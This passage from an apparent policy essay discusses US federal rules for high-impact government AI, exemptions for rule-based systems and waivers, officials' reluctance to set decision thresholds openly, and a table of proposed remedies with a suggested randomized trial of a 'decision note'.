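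The stricter rules cover only "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including fraud detection in government services and screening of job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If software ranks 500 applicants and a person reads the top 20, the software has power over people's careers, but whether the stricter rules cover it may depend on the meaning of the ordinary word "supports".

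These safeguards cover only systems that meet the definition of AI. Agencies are not allowed to exclude a system for being too simple, so a basic statistical formula like Allegheny's would qualify. But the definition leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", such as Robodebt's income averaging. A similar American scheme would probably escape the safeguards, although it would do the same harm.

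An agency can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". It must publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it, so outsiders can at least see how officials interpret "unacceptable".

When an agency buys software from a supplier that won't share its code or data, the agency still has to test the system, for instance by feeding it cases and studying the results. This is a practical answer to trade secrecy, because the agency can count wrongful flags without knowing the formula that produced them.

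### When officials would rather not choose

All these remedies depend on policymakers wanting to know what value choices they are making. Some won't, because a minister who approves a "higher-recall operating point" can blame the engineers for the wrongful investigations that result, but one who explicitly accepts 600 of them can expect newspapers to report that number. Legislators may also prefer to keep an aim vague.

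Procedural rules can make it harder for officials to act on this reluctance, which better information can't remove. If a system can't run until a named official has chosen a threshold and given a reason, an official who puts off the choice also holds up the system. The official might still sign whatever the engineers recommend, but an auditor or a journalist would then know whom to ask, which was hard to find out in most of the earlier cases.

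The case for each remedy rests on a different kind of evidence:

| Remedy | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording and stated effects | In use | Experiments on the public's reading and understanding |
| Public registers | In use | Counts of entries |
| Surveys for practitioners | Proposed, with a similar guide for differential privacy | Argument from examples |
| Ethical disclosure in standards | Proposed | Legal argument |
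| Decision note | Invented here | Indirect, from experiments on explaining epsilon |
| Contestable design | Proposed, with partial examples | Descriptions of tools |
| Technical staff in government | In use | Numbers of hires and appointments |
| Trusted experts for affected groups | Mostly proposed | A case study of the census |
| Public participation | In use | Case histories, with mixed results |
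| Reasons, records and public comment | In use for some decisions | Case histories |
| Impact assessments | In use | Comparisons of the rules, not of their effects |

Only the first row rests directly on controlled experiments.

A government could test the decision note fairly cheaply, because many agencies already write impact assessments and would only need to add a page. If 60 agencies were going to adopt the note over two years, the government could draw lots to decide which 30 start first, and compare them with the other 30 during the first year. Researchers would count how often the people in charge discussed a threshold, asked for another option or changed the recommended one. They should also measure how long approvals took, and interview some of the officials who signed without asking anything, because some of them will have read the note and agreed with it.
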